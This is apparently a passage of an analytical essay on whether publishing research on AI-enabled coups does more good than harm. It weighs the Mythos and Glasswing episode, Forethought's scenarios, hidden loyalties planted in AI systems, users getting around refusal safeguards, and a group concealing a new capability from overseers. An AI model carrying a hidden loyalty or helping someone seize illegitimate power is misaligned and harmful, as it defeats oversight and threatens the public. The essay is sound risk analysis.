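In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new AI model, Claude Mythos, because it could find and exploit software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations with important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because a smaller group could disrupt critical systems at a decisive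 moment. The post praises Glasswing as a precedent but objects that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves.

Anyone following AI news could see that one company had a strategically important capability and was choosing who else got it. A ruler might conclude that he needs a model of his own, or some hold over the company that has one. But nobody used Mythos to take power, so this was a much weaker lesson than a ruler's fall. The exclusivity also ended soon, when Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

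Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over military use of its models may have been more instructive. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a newsletter article, calls it a "warning shot". Officials and executives probably learned from it that control over AI is worth fighting for, but not how to turn that control into control over a country. Neither episode has any lesson about hidden loyalties, for which c has hardly changed.

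### Fiction, scenarios and advice from AI

Many people would reply that the basic ideas are obvious. Films have featured obedient robot armies for decades, and AI researchers publish scenarios in which a few people end up in charge. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls such a dictatorship "all-too-plausible". In one ending of the group's earlier *AI 2027*, a small oversight committee holds extreme power.

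This makes c high for the bare idea that somebody could seize power with AI. But an idea can be public for years before anyone acts on it, as al-Qaeda's late interest in biological weapons suggests. Many rulers have presumably seen robot armies in films without treating them as a policy option. A report that describes them as realistic within ten years might change that.

Published scenarios also undermine the assumption that analysis is dull. Forethought's report includes short fictional examples, such as a popular president who fills the government with loyal AI systems despite resignations and protests in the media. People forget stories more slowly than statistics, so a scenario written to make defenders pay attention also makes the idea more memorable for everyone else.

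A ruler could instead ask an AI model for advice. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Forethought wants them to add rules against helping with coups, but it warns that determined users may still get around such safeguards. People who run AI companies may be able to use versions without these restrictions. As capable models spread, more actors will be able to get this kind of advice, and publishing a method may only let them learn it sooner. In the earlier example, five actors each gained 0.4 percentage points a year from knowing a method. If an AI model would have explained it to them one year later, publishing adds 0.02 successes, compared with 0.06 if they would otherwise have learned it three years later.

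That calculation assumes that the ruler would think to ask and that the model could answer without the publication. But developers train models on published text, so the model may have learned the method from it. AI can also bring research to people who would never have found it otherwise. The Brazilian mayors needed a presenter to explain the studies on tax letters, but an official with an AI assistant can ask what is known about a problem. Better AI therefore probably raises both c and r, the share of actors whom a publication reaches, so the harm could go up or down.

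### Heads of state, officers and AI executives

Forethought thinks that heads of state, military officials and leaders of the main AI projects are the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Research on authoritarian learning is mostly about heads of state and their security services, and may not describe AI executives at all. AI executives have technical staff who can judge a paper, and they are already connected to this literature. Forethought's report cites essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and addresses many of its recommendations to AI companies.

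Executives also have no obvious equivalent of Qaddafi. Corporate scandals are probably the closest they have to a peer event. In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson discussed Volkswagen, whose staff built software to cheat emissions tests, as an example of a company coordinating a large illegal project. An executive could equally learn from Volkswagen that such projects get discovered.

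For AI executives, r may be close to 1, but c should be high too, because people who build AI systems can work out that they could give one a hidden loyalty. A paper is more likely to affect whether they consider doing it than whether they know how. In the August 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson says that few effective checks constrain these executives. He expects them to use AI to increase their own influence somewhat, but thinks they might stop short of creating a hidden loyalty. Publishing could deter them by showing that other people would look for hidden loyalties and treat one as an attempted coup. It could also tempt them if it suggested that their rivals were already considering it.

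A publication does most harm when it reaches someone who doesn't already know its contents and could act on them. AI executives could do a great deal with this research, but they already know most of its contents. The ruler of a small state may know little of it but has no access to the necessary systems. Davidson worries that refusing to sell advanced AI to autocracies would only delay their access, because China would eventually sell it to them. For now, the most worrying readers are probably senior politicians and military officers in the United States and China. They may have little technical knowledge, but they can influence what their armed forces buy and whose orders the machines follow.

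For these readers, timing is a partial reason to publish, because a plotter gains little from learning a method before the technology exists, while defenders need years to change laws and contracts. But a leader who understood the possibilities early could shape military purchasing before anyone else thought to object.

### If rulers ignore scholarship, defenders may too

If officials ignore scholarship until something dramatic happens, as the reassuring argument claims, then legislators and regulators will ignore it too. Publishing would then have smaller benefits as well as smaller risks.

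If the harm and the benefit shrink in proportion, the argument does not change whether publishing does more good than harm. Suppose a paper would cause 0.04 extra successes and prevent 0.06, for a net benefit of 0.02. If only a tenth as many people on each side pay attention, it causes 0.004 and prevents 0.006, for a net benefit of 0.002. Publishing is still better than not publishing, though it may no longer be worth the effort. Likewise, a harmful paper would do less harm but would still be harmful on balance. To justify publishing it, a researcher would need a reason to think that defenders pay more attention to scholarship than power-seekers do.

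The opposite could be true. One leader can act on an idea in secret, but passing a law takes a majority and usually some public attention. Davidson shared a similar worry with 80,000 Hours, that people seeking power might make full use of AI advice while politicians dismissed the AI's warnings as hypothetical. There are also few defenders. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on extreme AI-enabled power concentration and, as of September 2025, one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

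Davidson is nevertheless fairly optimistic, mainly because he thinks power is still widely distributed, people can foresee the danger, and almost everyone has an interest in preventing it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that talking about the problem could lead people to press companies for more internal controls. Both points assume that people will respond to analysis before anything dramatic happens. A researcher who justifies publishing by arguing that rulers ignore analysis can't also rely on this optimism without explaining why defenders would respond to it. Hadshar is more doubtful. She told 80,000 Hours that people have not suddenly become sensible about such dangers in the past, and that she is not betting on it now.

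Some companies have adopted safeguards without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic restricted Mythos before anyone had used it in a major attack, although it was responding to its own tests rather than to scholarship. In January 2026 it also published a new constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave and forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Forethought had recommended rules of this kind nine months earlier. The timing and resemblance are consistent with Forethought having influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic's staff could have thought of the rule themselves. The rule also would not stop a company's leaders from training another model without it.

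Governments have acted on forecasts too. Since 2012 the American military has required that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protecting employees who report serious dangers. But the weapons policy is mainly about preventing unintended attacks, and the Californian law is about catastrophic accidents and misuse. Measures against coups would have to restrict the politicians who adopt them, so these examples are only modest evidence that legislators would act. Davidson told AXRP that programming military robots to follow the president's instructions might be completely legal under current American law.

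Waiting for an event would be risky for defenders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI greatly accelerates technological progress. It also recommends raising awareness now, so that officials need less time to catch up when they have to decide. Even a paper that legislators ignore for years could be useful after a minor scare, when they start looking for ready-made proposals. But the first dramatic event might be a successful coup. Forethought thinks the leaders of such a coup could stay in power indefinitely, in which case only people in other countries could use the lesson.

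### Choosing what to publish

A researcher can publish some parts of a study and withhold others. The table below applies the formula to five such choices, using invented values. As in the earlier example, there are 20 actors, and on average one of them would succeed without the publication. The number of extra successes therefore equals the share of the existing risk that a publication must prevent to break even.

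| What the researcher releases | r | c | u | Extra successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general warning | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Safeguards | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Warning signs | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Detailed methods, to everyone | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Detailed methods, to a short list of people | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.028 |

Davidson's own estimate gives some idea of how much risk a publication might prevent. He told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is about 10 per cent, which he called "very made up". He reasoned roughly that somebody has to try something egregious before the world has put checks in place, and that the attempt then has to succeed. Giving each step a 40 per cent chance makes the total 16 per cent. If a publication led to earlier safeguards and so reduced the first step to 38 per cent, the total would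 fall to 15.2 per cent, which would prevent 5 per cent of the risk. On these numbers, that reduction would easily justify a general warning or a paper on safeguards, but not publishing detailed methods, which would have to prevent 14 per cent of the risk.

A general warning reaches the most people but gives them little new information. The formula leaves out the danger that such a warning could start a scramble for power. Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours, first published in April 2025, points out that people who think everyone else is trying to consolidate power may try to seize it first. Publicity could also provoke opposition to safeguards from those who would gain from concentrated power. Hadshar suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and thinks most people should keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly. The coups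 report, also published in April 2025, has a blunter subtitle, *How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*. That wording probably attracts more defenders as well as more of the wrong readers.

Work on safeguards is harder to misuse, but some safeguards reduce the risk from one group while raising the risk from another. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours the example of audits for hidden loyalties. These would make it harder for a company to seize power, but would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly adding a way to disable its systems if the government abused them. If audits reduced the risk from companies from 6 to 3 per cent and raised the risk from the government from 6 to 7 per cent, the net benefit would be 2 percentage points rather than 3. A president could also take the warnings about AI companies as a reason to put allies in charge of them.

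Warning signs help defenders notice an attempt early, and Davidson discusses some in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*. Plotters can read the same list and hide what they are doing, so the safest signs to publish are ones they can avoid only by giving up an advantage. For example, Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a group planning to seize power might start by failing to report an impressive new capability. To avoid showing this sign, the group would have to report the capability and give up its secrecy.

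The best argument for releasing detailed methods is that defenders need to know what to test for, but this applies mainly to specialists. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties needs to know how someone might create them, while a legislator can require the audit without knowing. Forethought argues that safeguards could work partly because leaders may consider seizing power only when they have a clear opportunity. By the same reasoning, a paper that points out an opportunity could do harm if it appears before the safeguards are in place.

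Researchers could instead send the details to a limited group. Forethought recommends that AI companies do something similar with sensitive information. They would publish redacted versions and give the rest to several trusted parties, including government officials, legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and many of the company's own employees.

But many of the people with the authority to prevent a coup are also best placed to attempt one. The value of r in the table's last row assumes that one of the 20 actors is on the list. Sending the details only to the government would strengthen it against the companies, and sending them only to executives would do the reverse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem, in which some AI risks are a reason to restrict information about AI research, but the concentration of power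 is a reason to spread it. A mixed list of political rivals, auditors and company staff would reduce the risk of helping one side, but a longer list is more likely to leak, and leaked secrets may attract more attention than an ordinary paper.
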